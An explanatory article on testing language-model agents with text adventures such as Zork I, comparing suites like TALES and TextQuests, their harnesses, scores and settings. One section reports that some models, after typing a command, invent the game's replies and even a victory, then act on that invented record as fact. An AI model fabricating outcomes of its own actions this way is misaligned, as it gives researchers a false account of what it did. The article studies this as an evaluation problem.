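# Evaluating language-model agents on text-adventure games: scores, loops and the help command

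## How a text adventure is played, and how a language model plays one

A text adventure, also called interactive fiction, is a computer game made entirely of prose. The program describes a place, the player types a short command in English, and the program prints what happens next. *Colossal Cave Adventure* (1976) was the first well-known example. In 1977, four members of a computing research group at MIT set out to write a better one, *Zork*. Their company, Infocom, later split it into three games for home computers. Researchers testing AI players have often used the first, *Zork I* (1980). Since about 2023, researchers have also used text adventures to test how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, act over many steps.

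### The opening of Zork I

At the start of *Zork I*, the player is outdoors beside a white house with a boarded-up front door. The only object in sight is a mailbox. The text the game prints, here and after every command, is called the observation. The game prints a ">" sign below the observation, and the player types a command there.

Suppose the player types "open mailbox". The parser, the part of the game that reads commands, compares the words with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed set of sentence forms, and the game either carries out the command or rejects it. Here the mailbox opens, and the new observation mentions a leaflet inside. A command and the observation that follows it make up one step.

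*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) includes the log of a computer player's opening, with the score after each command. The player takes the leaflet, walks south and then east around the house, and finds a window slightly ajar. It opens the window and climbs into the kitchen, which raises the score from 0 to 10. The next room holds a trophy case, a sword, a brass lantern and a large rug. Pushing the rug aside uncovers a trap door. "Take all" picks up the sword and the lantern but leaves the trophy case and the rug, with a line of explanation for each. Going down through the trap door earns another 25 points. The door crashes shut overhead and the game prints, "It is pitch black. You are likely to be eaten by a grue." Grues are monsters that kill players who move around without a light. The player turns on the lantern, walks through two more rooms and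 takes a painting worth 4 points, bringing the score to 39 after fifteen commands.

Players call every location a room, even a stretch of forest, and call the objects they carry their inventory. *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (Kostka, Kwiecień and colleagues, 2017) points out that going south and then north does not always lead back to the same room, which is one reason players draw maps.

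The parser accepts far fewer phrasings than an English speaker would, and a newcomer spends a good part of the first hour rewording commands. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, an article last updated in April 2026, includes full transcripts of *Zork I* played by one person and several language models. The person typed "take air pump" and got the reply "That sentence isn't one I recognize"; "take pump" worked. In the transcript of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, the model typed "dig" and the game asked what to dig in. The model answered "sand", and the game replied that the sentence had no verb. The command "dig in sand with shovel" then made a hole.

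### Treasures, death and unwinnable states

The aim of *Zork I* is to find 19 treasures and put them in the trophy case. The player typically earns points for first picking up a treasure and again for putting it in the case. When the score reaches the maximum of 350, an ancient map appears that leads to the sequel. A walkthrough is a written list of commands that completes a game. Hausknecht and colleagues used a 400-step walkthrough for *Zork I*, and according to Affine Layer, a fast solution takes 228 moves.

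Besides solving puzzles, the player has to cope with a weight limit on the inventory, a lantern battery that runs down, and a thief who roams the underground rooms stealing treasures. Fights depend partly on chance, so the same commands can succeed in one run and get the player killed in the next.

Death in *Zork I* usually doesn't end the game. In the GPT-5.4 Pro run, the thief killed the player, and the game revived the player in the forest, empty-handed. The model then recovered the lost treasures, drained a reservoir, emptied a coal mine and rode a boat down a river, until all 19 treasures were in the case. After 361 moves, the "score" command returned 340 points out of 350. The player had lost 10 points by dying, and the map appears only at the full score. The model took treasures out and put them back, closed and reopened the case, and left the room and came back, but the map never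 appeared. At move 382 the model typed "restart".

This was an unwinnable state, in which the player can no longer complete the game without restarting or restoring an earlier save. The observations gave no sign of it when it arose, hundreds of moves earlier. IFWiki's *Zork I* page rates the game "Cruel" on the scale that players use to warn one another of such traps. The run also shows that a single score can describe a game badly. Affine Layer's table lists the run at 15 points, apparently the score in the fresh game when the run reached its limit, although the article's text ranks GPT-5.4 Pro above every other model tested.

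### A program between the game and the model

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it play, somebody has to write a harness, the program that connects the model to the game, and the simplest harness repeats a short cycle:

1. The game prints an observation.
2. The harness adds the observation to the record of play so far and sends this to the model, along with some standing instructions.
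3. The model returns a piece of text.
4. The harness types that text into the game as a command and notes any change in the score.

The cycle stops when the game ends or when the player reaches the step limit, the number of commands it may send in one run. Affine Layer set the limit at 200 and raised it to 400 for the stronger models.

Its short instructions explain that text after a ">" sign is the model's own earlier input, ask for one line of at most 80 characters, and set the goal of collecting all the treasures in as few actions as possible. The model then gets the manual, a map (if it can process images), a complete guide to beating the game, and a full transcript of the game so far. The person who played for comparison had the same material and scored the full 350 points in 360 actions.

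The harness enters everything the model writes as a game command, even text the model didn't mean as one. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, dropped its lantern just before going through the trap door and spent the rest of the run in the dark. Its last output was a message suggesting a fresh start to anyone who might be watching. The harness entered this as a command, and it had no effect. When its output length wasn't capped, one of the DeepSeek models wrote several commands at once and made up the game's replies to them.

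### Why researchers use these games

The most obvious advantage of testing language models on text adventures is that the games take place entirely in text, so the models can play without adaptation. They still need ordinary knowledge of the world. Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* gives the example of a person going underground who remembers seeing a lantern in an earlier room and knows what it is for.

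The player sees only a small part of the world at a time, so researchers model the game as a partially observable Markov decision process. The game has a hidden state *s*, which includes where everything is, which doors are open and how much battery the lantern has left. A command *a* moves the game to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The player then gets an observation *o*, which reveals a little of *s′*, and a reward *r*, the change in the score. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) defines the player's goal as choosing commands that maximise the expected value of *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, where *γ* is a number that makes later points count for less than earlier ones. Because *s* is hidden, a good player has to keep its own record of it.

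Rewards are rare. Hausknecht and colleagues counted about nine steps between rewards in *Zork I*, even for a player who follows the walkthrough. In *9:05*, a short game about a man late for work, the only point comes at the end, 22 commands in. A player that has made a mistake may therefore get no signal from the score for a long time.

Text adventures also allow a huge number of possible commands. With a vocabulary of 700 words, there are 700⁴, or about 240 billion, possible four-word commands. Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that a parser might accept 100 million of these, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. In *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition*, Atkinson, Baier and colleagues (2018) considered this the most important property of all, and traced it to a distinction drawn by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. If a monkey is in a room with a chair, a stick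 and some bananas hanging out of reach, whether some sequence of actions gets the bananas is a separate question from whether the monkey could find out that those actions exist. They argue that most game-playing contests test only the first question, because the list of legal moves comes with the game. Typed text is also a finite set of moves, but they point out that random typing is far less likely to have any effect than random button-pressing in a shooting game or random legal moves in chess, and the figures above support this.

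The last reason for using text adventures is that they are cheap to run. The games work on almost any computer, the player's mistakes harm nobody, and scoring needs no human judge. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* page, which presents a later suite of 25 Infocom games, also stresses how easy such play is to evaluate. The model can be expensive, though. Affine Layer paid $32.61 per hundred actions for GPT-5.4 Pro and waited 92 seconds for each action, so its 400 actions cost about $130 and took roughly ten hours.

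### From the first competition to ChatGPT

Other programs played text adventures through the cycle of observation and command before language models did. From 2016 to 2018 Atkinson and colleagues ran the Text-Based Adventure AI Competition, whose framework sent each entrant the game's text and received a command in return. In the first two years every entrant played the same game, which a designer had written for the competition.

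An agent from Brigham Young University (BYU) won the 2016 competition with 18 points out of 100. It picked nouns out of the observation and paired them with verbs from a list of about a hundred, using word statistics from Wikipedia to guess which verbs suited which nouns. Golovin, a 2017 entrant from the University of Wrocław, used about 250,000 command patterns that Kostka and colleagues had extracted from walkthroughs, tutorials and the text of other games. It had learned its vocabulary from 3,000 fantasy books and had a special mode for fights. In its makers' trial on 50 games, Golovin did better than the BYU agent on 12 and worse on 11, but it scored zero in the competition because it could not get past the first puzzle.

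The organisers concluded that a single game was a poor test, since one unsolved puzzle can block the rest of the game. In 2018 they ran all the agents on 20 games, with 1,000 steps each, and averaged the normalised score, which is points earned as a percentage of the game's maximum. The BYU agent, which had twice won on the purpose-built game, came last with 0.79%, though that score came from a single run. Golovin scored 1.45%. NAIL, a new entrant from Microsoft that kept a record of the places and objects it had found, scored highest with 2.56%.

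A baseline program that picked at random from eight commands, including the compass directions and "take all", scored 1.66%, more than any agent before NAIL. Many of the available points came from starting a game, walking about or picking things up. Low scores on these games can therefore mean very little, so it is useful to compare an agent's score with a random player's.

Researchers then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times over and shifts towards the commands that led to points. The strongest agent in the tests of Hausknecht and colleagues, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), learned a value *Q*(*o*, *a*) for each observation and command, an estimate of the points still to come. After each step it computed the error

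*δ* = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*o′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*o*, *a*),

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next command, minus the earlier estimate, and adjusted *Q* to make the error smaller. DRRN did not have to invent commands. At every step it received a list of the admissible actions, those that would work at that moment, which the software computes from the game's internal state and which an ordinary player never sees.

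DRRN averaged 10.7% across 32 games, compared with 4.9% for NAIL and 1.8% for random play. On *Zork I*, it averaged 32.6 points after about 1.6 million practice steps. That is slightly less than the 35 points the same agent earns in the log of the opening, where it reaches the cellar in its first eleven commands. Hausknecht and colleagues attribute the low average to the darkness, mazes and fights that begin in the cellar.

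In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT play *Zork I* with almost no preparation. A person copied each observation and the list of admissible actions into the chat, then typed ChatGPT's chosen command into the game. ChatGPT scored 10 points, as many as a player gets for climbing in through the kitchen window. When the person also reminded it of its previous command and current score, it reached 15. Sometimes it did not pick a command, and when the person pressed it until it did, the scores rose to 35 without the reminders and 40 with them. The score of 40 is slightly above the 38.8 of the best trained agent in the comparison, but ChatGPT had a good deal of human help.

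Tsai and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could keep track of the hidden world. They gave it the first 70 steps of a walkthrough and asked how to get from one room to another. It answered 39.4% of these questions correctly. On two-step routes that reversed paths in the walkthrough, it got 3.8% right, compared with about 1% for guessing. They also asked it after each of the 70 steps what it should aim for next. It gave a sensible goal 17 times, but more often it named the next action instead.

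These results come from a few conversations with one early chatbot and are now of historical interest. ChatGPT scored 10 points in 2023, while GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 340 before it restarted in 2026. Models improved greatly in that time, but GPT-5.4 Pro also had a guide to the entire game, whereas ChatGPT had a list of commands that would work. The two scores alone don't show how much of the difference came from the better model and how much from the better instructions.

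## Choosing the games: generated worlds and games written for people

The 2016–2018 competition showed that a single game makes a poor test, so researchers now use collections of games. Some collections come from a program that generates games to order, and others contain games that people wrote for other people to enjoy. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the two test different kinds of generalisation. Generated games have a controlled vocabulary and layout, whereas the language and puzzles of human-written games follow no common grammar.

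### How TextWorld builds a game

Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) introduced *TextWorld*, a program that generates text adventures. They wanted games simple enough for the learning agents of the time, which could not cope with *Zork*.

Inside a TextWorld game, the world is a list of facts, such as in(apple, fridge) and at(player, kitchen). Rules turn some facts into others. The rule for taking food out of a container is, in slightly simplified notation,

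at(player, *R*), at(*C*, *R*), open(*C*), in(*F*, *C*) → at(player, *R*), at(*C*, *R*), open(*C*), in(*F*, inventory)

where *R* stands for any room, *C* for any container and *F* for any food. The player and the container have to be in the same room, and the container has to be open. Only the last fact changes, as the food moves to the player's inventory. Since the rules cover everything that can happen, TextWorld can list the admissible actions exactly by checking which rules fit the current facts.

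The generator lays out rooms by a random walk on a grid and scatters objects among them. It then looks for a quest, a chain of actions in which each action needs something that the previous one produced. It can do this backwards from the ending. For example, if the game should end with the player eating an apple, the player must first be holding it, so the generator creates an apple in the player's inventory. It then creates a fridge, moves the apple into it and closes it. The game starts there, and the player has to open the fridge, take the apple and eat it. Every generated game can be won from its opening position, but not necessarily from every position the player can reach later.

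A grammar then turns the facts into prose by filling in templates. It gives objects names like "dusty cup" and uses adjectives as hints, so that a red key opens a red chest. Researchers can set the number of rooms, the length of the quest and how much the opening instructions give away, from every action to nothing. After each command, TextWorld updates a sequence of actions that would still win the game, and it can reward progress by giving a positive reward if the sequence gets shorter and a negative one if it gets longer.

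### A cooking game from recipe to reward

Tests of language models mostly use TextWorld's cooking games. Microsoft released 4,440 of these for a competition, in 222 types of 20 games each, according to *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (2019). The name of each type lists what makes it difficult. In "recipe3+take3+cook+cut+open+go12", the recipe has three ingredients, and the player must find all three, cook and cut them, and open things along the way in a house of twelve rooms.

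An easier type has one room and one ingredient, which needs both cutting and cooking. Suppose the recipe calls for a diced, roasted bell pepper. A successful game goes like this:

1. The player examines the cookbook and learns the recipe. As *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022) points out, this earns no points.
2. The player opens the fridge and takes the pepper, for 1 point.
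3. The player takes the knife and dices the pepper, for 1 point.
4. The player cooks the pepper with the oven, for 1 point.
5. The player types "prepare meal" in the kitchen, for 1 point.
6. The player eats the meal, for the fifth and last point.

In the grammar that *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) lists, the oven roasts food, the stove fries it and the barbecue grills it, so a player who puts the pepper on the stove gets a fried pepper and loses the game. The instructions in *BALROG* (2024), another suite of games, include a warning about using the wrong appliance.

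In the cooking games, the player earns a point each time they find, cut or cook an ingredient as the recipe requires, plus one point for preparing the meal and one for eating it. A game with three ingredients that all have to be found, cut and cooked is therefore worth 11 points, which matches the maximum Microsoft gives for the hardest of the ten cooking levels in common use. That level takes 44 moves. The easiest level needs no cutting or cooking and takes 7 moves for 3 points.

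### Games written for people

Hausknecht and colleagues instead tested trained agents on existing games, using their software Jericho, which gives a computer player access to the games. Jericho supports 56 games, all scored in points, from Infocom titles such as *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* to hobbyists' work such as the horror story *Anchorhead*. More than a thousand other games will run under Jericho, but it can't track their scores.

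Jericho decompiles each game to extract the words its parser recognizes and its command templates, which are commands with blanks, such as "put ... in ...". *Zork I* has 697 words and 237 templates. Jericho also reads the object tree, where the game records the location of each object. To find the admissible actions, it saves the game, fills the templates with the objects at hand, and tries each resulting command, restoring the save after each attempt. It keeps the commands that change the tree. This method can miss a command that changes only things outside the tree, although Hausknecht and colleagues say such misses are rare.

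### The suites

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines TextWorld and Jericho with three other frameworks. Every model plays its 122 tasks through the same simple harness. The figures here come from the latest version, which includes runs up to October 2026. It uses ten TextWorld cooking games, one per difficulty level, and 54 Jericho games, leaving out two that crashed or had engine errors.

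*TextWorldExpress* (2022) provides versions of popular TextWorld games that run about a thousand times faster than the originals, along with some new games. Its parser is stricter, though, and rejects near-synonyms of the commands it expects. TALES takes 16 tasks from it, including a cooking game, a hunt for a coin, arithmetic and sorting. Nine of the 16 are versions of Simon Says, a game that Cui and colleagues added.

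ALFWorld is a simulated home in which the player does chores, such as putting a mug on a desk, heating an apple and placing it in the fridge, or putting two CDs in a safe. The player can hold only one object at a time. ALFWorld originally combined text with images, but TALES uses only the text.

ScienceWorld's tasks come from elementary-school science and include melting lead, growing fruit and finding out whether a substance conducts electricity. Many tasks have several solutions. For example, the player can heat something in the kitchen oven or in the workshop's blast furnace.

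Two suites outside TALES also appear often. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 Infocom games that can take a person more than 30 hours. The harness saves the game at every step, so the model can go back to any earlier point. Some of the games, including *Zork I* and *Wishbringer*, are also in Jericho, so good results on both suites are not independent evidence. BALROG mixes text adventures with other games, such as *NetHack*. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page lists three TextWorld tasks, which each model plays between 5 and 25 times. In BALROG, the player is given the command forms and an explanation of how the kitchen works, while in TALES the player has to find these out, so their TextWorld scores aren't comparable.

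| Collection | Games | Average walkthrough length (steps) | Reply to a failed command | Intermediate rewards | Unwinnable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, in TALES | 10 | 13.7 | Specific | Yes | Yes |
| TextWorldExpress, in TALES | 16 | 33.1 | Specific | Yes | Yes |
| ALFWorld, in TALES | 12 | 5.8 | Always "Nothing happens" | No | No |
| ScienceWorld, in TALES | 30 | 41.7 | Specific | Yes | Yes, but the player can reset |
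| Jericho, in TALES | 54 | 87.2 reported, over 150 in full | Specific | In most games | Yes |
| TextQuests | 25 | Hundreds | Specific | Yes | Yes, but the player can go back |
| TextWorld, in BALROG | 3 | – | Specific | Yes | Yes |

Cui and colleagues report an average walkthrough length of 87.2 steps for Jericho, which is too low. They also list how each walkthrough's score grows, and 33 of the 54 walkthroughs are still earning points after step 100, 17 of them after step 300. The true average must therefore be over 150 steps. Cutting every walkthrough off at 100 steps, the step limit in TALES, would give an average of about 87.2.

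### What a failure means in each collection

In Jericho, a low score after 100 steps may only mean that the run was too short. Walkthroughs reach the full score within 100 steps in 20 of the 54 games, and on average they earn 58.2% of the points by then. In TextWorld and ALFWorld, a player has several times as many steps as it needs, so running out of steps usually means that it got lost or stuck.

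The reply to a failed command determines how much the player can learn from its mistake. In most of these games, the reply shows whether the parser didn't understand the command or understood it but can't carry it out at the moment. A model that keeps repeating a command after such a reply is ignoring useful information. ALFWorld answers every error with "Nothing happens", so the player can't tell whether it used the wrong wording, stood in the wrong place or tried to pick up an object with its hands full. A failure in ALFWorld may therefore come from never finding the right phrasing, even if the model understood the chore. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.8% on TextWorld and only 28.3% on ALFWorld, where the average solution takes fewer than six steps.

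TextWorldExpress explains its errors, but its strict parser can make a model fail because of how it words a command. A command that works in the original TextWorld may not work in this faster version.

Intermediate rewards show how far a failed player got. On the second cooking level, which has four points, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged exactly 25% because it picked up the ingredient and earned nothing after that. In ALFWorld, a model that heats the apple but leaves it on the wrong shelf scores zero, the same as a model that never moves. Jericho gives fewer intermediate rewards than the table suggests. The only point in *9:05* comes at the end, and in four other games the walkthrough earns nothing in its first 50 steps.

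In games with unwinnable states, one early mistake can decide the whole run. A model that fries the pepper at step 10 can't recover, however sensibly it plays the other 90 steps, and its final score depends little on how it played them. ScienceWorld reduces this problem by letting the player reset, but the player first has to realise that it needs to. ALFWorld has no unwinnable states, so the player can still succeed at any point before the step limit.

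### Where models stand after 100 steps

Cui and colleagues tested 76 model configurations, most of them five times on every task. The table shows the average normalised scores of some of these configurations, in per cent. The total counts every task equally.

| Player | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (one run) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 22.8 | 64.2 |
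| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 22.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 16.9 | 61.3 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 100.0 | 91.9 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 80.6 | 56.7 | 61.4 | 5.6 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 50.3 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 2.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | 24.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | – | 20.0 | – |
| Walkthrough | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.2 | 81.5 |

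The ten models with the highest totals have almost no room to improve on TextWorld. Eight scored 100%, and the other two, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra, lost points only on the hardest cooking level. Eight of the ten also scored 100% on ALFWorld, and all ten scored between 90% and 97% on ScienceWorld.

On Jericho the same ten models scored between 14.5% and 22.8%. Cui and colleagues ran the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only on Jericho. Astra's 24.9% is the best result at 100 steps, a little over two fifths of what the walkthroughs earn in the same number of steps. Part of the shortfall comes from the step limit, since Astra reached 66.9% with 500 steps.

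The limit doesn't fully explain the low scores and unfinished games, though. Seven of the Jericho games can be completed in 50 steps, but even the best models that Cui and colleagues examined closely, which didn't include Astra, failed to complete them consistently. In that comparison, models that reasoned before acting averaged 16.2% on Jericho but completed only 3.6% of their runs. The strongest models that didn't reason first averaged 10.0%.

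The leaderboard on Microsoft's TALES page shows older figures. It ranks o3 first with 58.7%, but the same score puts o3 eighth in the latest version.

### What a solved collection is still good for

A collection of games can still rank weaker models when the best ones all score 100%. Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models come in a range of sizes, measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On TextWorld, the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters scored zero, while those with 4, 9 and 27 billion scored 37.7%, 73.3% and 92.0%. On Jericho, all five scored between 0.3% and 7.7%. Someone building a small model would therefore learn much more from TextWorld's cooking games than from Jericho games such as *Zork*.

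Easy games are also a quick way to check the harness. When a strong model does badly in a one-room kitchen, the cause may well be how the harness passes text between the model and the game. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 35.5% on TextWorld, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94.9%. A gap that large is a good reason to read the transcripts before concluding that the newer model is worse at following recipes.

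Cui and colleagues also argue that measuring a harness's contribution requires the same model's score in the plain harness. If a model completed every game in Jericho using an elaborate harness with a memory and automatic summaries, the score of 100% alone would not show how much the harness had contributed. They expect Jericho to remain useful for weaker models even after the best ones have solved it without help.

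### Simon Says

Cui and colleagues recommend starting with a much simpler game, Simon Says, before any of these. The basic version gives the player one action to repeat at each turn. The memory version gives the whole list at the start, and the player has to carry out the actions in order. Each correct action earns a point, and any mistake sends the player back to the beginning. The lists contain 10, 50 or 100 actions. The step limit is 100, so a single mistake in the longest game makes a full score impossible.

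The game has no puzzles and requires no exploration. It tests whether a model can keep following an instruction over many steps, which every other task in the suite also requires. Cui and colleagues advise not testing a model further if it fails this game, to avoid paying for long runs that are bound to fail.

To support this advice, they compared each model's average Simon Says score with its total on TALES and found a Pearson correlation of 0.79. This coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Squaring 0.79 gives 0.62, so a straight-line fit on the Simon Says scores accounts for about 62% of the variation in the totals.

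That figure is somewhat inflated because the nine Simon Says games are part of TALES and so count on both sides of the comparison. They make up only 7% of the tasks, however, so the overlap is unlikely to account for most of the correlation. A more serious limit is that the models range from nearly helpless to very strong, and a simple test can separate those extremes even if it barely distinguishes the strongest models from one another. On TextWorldExpress, where more than half the tasks are Simon Says, the older GPT-4.1 scored 92.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra 81.9%, but on Jericho, GPT-4.1 scored 6.8% and Terra 14.5%.

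## Setting up the run: history, command format, saving and the step limit

TALES (Cui et al.) and TextQuests (Phan et al.) both have models play *Zork I* for up to 500 steps and send the model the whole game so far at every step. They differ in most other settings, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other for reasons unrelated to the games.

| Setting | TALES, 500-step runs | TextQuests |
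|---|---|---|
| Record of past steps | Every observation and command | Every observation and command, with a short reason for each command |
| Reasoning before a command | Maximum effort | High effort |
| Form of a command | Action tool for GPT-6 Astra, plain text for Claude Opus 5.5 | A structured block holding a reason and a command |
| Going back | Commands for saving, restoring and undoing are blocked | The game saves at every step, and the model can return to any of them |

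### How much of the game the model sees

A language model sees earlier commands and observations only if the harness includes them in the prompt. Given only the latest observation, a model in the forest in *Zork I* couldn't tell whether it had already been inside the house.

*Bayesian Language Decision* (2026) measured the effect of history length in BabyAI, a small simulated world in which an agent carries out simple instructions. Of 125 tasks, the agent completed 13.6% with no history, 54.4% with the last four interactions, 60.0% with the last eight and 59.2% with the last twelve. The last two figures differ by a single task. A separate planner that set the agent's goals always received the last four interactions, so even the agent with no history had some indirect memory.

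A short window like this suits small tasks. In a text adventure, an object from the first few rooms may become useful hundreds of steps later, so it makes sense to keep the whole record. But a model may still use that record poorly. In *Wishbringer*, most of the models Phan and colleagues tested climbed a cliff and then couldn't find their way down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had typed on the way up.

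A longer history can even make an agent do worse. *GameWorld* (2026) varied the history length in 34 games that models play by looking at screenshots. For agents that chose meaningful actions, a longer history improved progress modestly but raised the input from about 1,300 to 3,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the time per step from 5.5 to 8.6 seconds. For agents that sent low-level computer input, progress fell steadily and the time per step rose from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds. *GameWorld*'s explanation is that a list of low-level inputs is hard to interpret later. Text adventures should be closer to the first case, since a command like "open window" still makes sense 200 steps later.

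Small models may also run out of tokens before they reach the step limit. *Memorilla* (2026) had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters play TextWorld games with a limit of 50 turns and a record of play that could not exceed 4,096 tokens. With the plain record, the model used up the tokens first in 71% of runs. Adding a compact memory, trained for the purpose, cut that share to 58% and raised the average success rate over three attempts from 18.6% to 24.2%. An untrained version of the memory lowered the success rate to 15.3%.

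*AgentOdyssey* (2026) also tested a similar small model on generated text games, giving it the full record, summaries or no memory. The version with the full record used about 64,000 tokens and the one with no memory about 1,000, but both scored 1 on the main quest measure. The version with summaries scored 0, and a human player scored 9. A model that can hardly play the game will score close to zero whatever the harness sends it, so these scores don't show that history is unimportant.

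For very long runs, some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary when the record reaches a set length. Epoch AI does this at 250,000 tokens in a benchmark built on a card game, and the agents can keep exact details only by taking notes. Epoch found that only Claude Fable models benefited significantly from a higher threshold. It used to run each model at two thresholds and take the better result, and its leaderboard still uses those results for older models. This slightly favours them, because the better of two noisy scores is on average higher than a single score. TextQuests hasn't needed compaction. In the token counts Phan and colleagues published for six models, the longest input was about 140,000 tokens after 500 steps.

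The harness should also keep earlier runs out of the record, unless the evaluation tests learning between attempts. *Playing With AI* (2026) used a very simple script to pass text between *Zork I* and several chatbots, with two prompts and five runs for each combination of chatbot and prompt. The runs shared nothing explicitly, but each model had access to its previous chats and may have drawn on them. If it did, the later runs were not fresh attempts, and the spread across the five runs is a poor measure of how much the model's play varies by chance.

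### Reasoning before each command

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much they reason. TALES runs most of these models at high reasoning effort, caps others at 1,024 reasoning tokens per step, and runs older models without reasoning.

More reasoning brought small and inconsistent gains. OpenAI's o3 scored 14.2% on Jericho at low effort, 15.7% at medium and 16.1% at high. Its total across TALES was highest at medium effort (58.7%, against 58.0% at high and 54.8% at low), mostly because of ALFWorld, where its scores varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total was 52.5% with reasoning and 52.1% without, and it did slightly worse on Jericho with reasoning.

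A token cap doesn't determine how much a model reasons. When Cui and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cap to 4,096 tokens on *Zork I*, it never used more than 700, while o3 used up to 5,000. o3's longest stretches of reasoning didn't come at obviously important points in the game.

In TextQuests, models that wrote more per step generally made more progress, but the benefit shrank beyond a certain amount. Phan and colleagues point out that many steps only involve walking from one room to another. A model would use fewer tokens if it reasoned at length about puzzles and very little about these moves.

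GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played Jericho at maximum effort, whereas most of the other leading models played at high effort. That difference may explain part of Astra's 2.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5 after 100 steps, reported in the last section. Fable 5 also had only one run.

The harness also determines how much of the model's reasoning stays in the record. TALES keeps only observations and commands, and Affine Layer also discarded the models' reasoning after every step of its *Zork I* runs. A model that works out at step 40 why it needs to drain the reservoir may then have to work it out again at step 41. In TextQuests, the model writes a brief reason with each command, and the harness keeps that reason but discards the longer thinking behind it. If these notes are good, the model can use them to carry a plan through many steps.

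### Plain text or an action tool

TALES normally types the model's whole response into the game. Cui and colleagues chose this because code that tidies up a model's output tends to become a set of special fixes for particular models. Affine Layer's experience supports this choice. It first filtered the models' commands, which confused o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer. After Affine Layer removed the filter, o3-pro mostly stopped repeating the same command.

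Sending the model's whole response to the game works only if the model stops after one command, and Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often didn't. For example, a model standing outside the window in *Zork I* might write "open window", then invent the game's reply, more commands and replies, and perhaps a victory. The game receives all of this as input. The invented text also stays in the record as the model's own previous turn, and Cui and colleagues found that the model went on to treat it as fact. It might then act as if it were in the kitchen or had already won.

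Cui and colleagues audited Jericho runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 played this way. Of 1,100 responses, 478 (43%) contained an imagined continuation. On matched games, the model's average best score fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. The sample is small, since 1,100 responses would fill only eleven runs of 100 steps. It also appears to be easy, since Opus 4.8 averaged 17.3% on Jericho as a whole once the problem was fixed. Even so, a loss of more than 30 percentage points is far larger than the gaps between the leading models. A researcher who had not read the transcripts could easily have concluded that the newer model was much worse at adventure games.

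The fix was an action tool, a function the model calls with a command as its argument. The harness sends only that argument to the game. Cui and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to submit commands through the tool instead of typing them directly.

This raises the question of whether the tool itself makes the game easier. To check, Cui and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, which could play without the tool, five times each way:

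| Claude Opus 4.6 | Jericho | ScienceWorld | TextWorldExpress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 16.2 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 60.4 |
| Action tool | 17.8 | 91.0 | 98.6 | 61.2 |

It scored 100% on TextWorld and ALFWorld both with plain text and with the tool. On Jericho, the standard deviation between runs was 1.2 points with plain text and 1.8 with the tool, so a difference of 1.6 could easily be chance. The control run makes it very unlikely that the tool accounts for much of the newer models' scores, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, which would matter near the top of the table. GPT-5.4, which typed its commands as plain text, scored 16.9% on Jericho, above Opus 4.6 without the tool and below Opus 4.6 with it.

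One could also object that the tool undermines one reason for using text adventures. Cui and colleagues favour these games partly because the model acts in ordinary language, without a structured interface that might itself cause failures. They defend the tool as a standard interface that doesn't repair the model's output. That is reasonable, but TALES gives the tool only to models that need it, which is still a kind of adjustment for particular models. The best answer is to publish scores for both formats, as they did for Opus 4.6.

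The problem may not last, since Claude Opus 5.5 plays in plain text without inventing replies. In the 500-step runs, GPT-6 Astra used an action tool, so the comparison between the two models also mixes two command formats.

TextQuests avoids much of the trouble through its response format. The model returns a block with a reason field and an action field, and the harness adds only these two fields to the record. Any replies the model invents outside the block would be dropped. This keeps stray text out of the game, but it could also hide a fault that a researcher would want to know about.

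### Saving, restoring and giving up

People who played Infocom games saved often, especially before doing anything dangerous. TextQuests saves for the model automatically, and the model can go back by typing "restore" and a step number.

A player that dies in a fight at step 212 can restore the game to step 205 and try another route while keeping the record of what went wrong. It can also recover from an unwinnable state if it notices the problem and can work out when it arose.

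Phan and colleagues compared runs with and without this feature. After 500 steps, it raised the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10% and that of the weaker Grok 3 Mini by 6%. For comparison, adding hints to runs with the feature raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress from 23.2% to 60.6%. Saving helped more capable models more, presumably because they are better at deciding when to go back and what to try instead.

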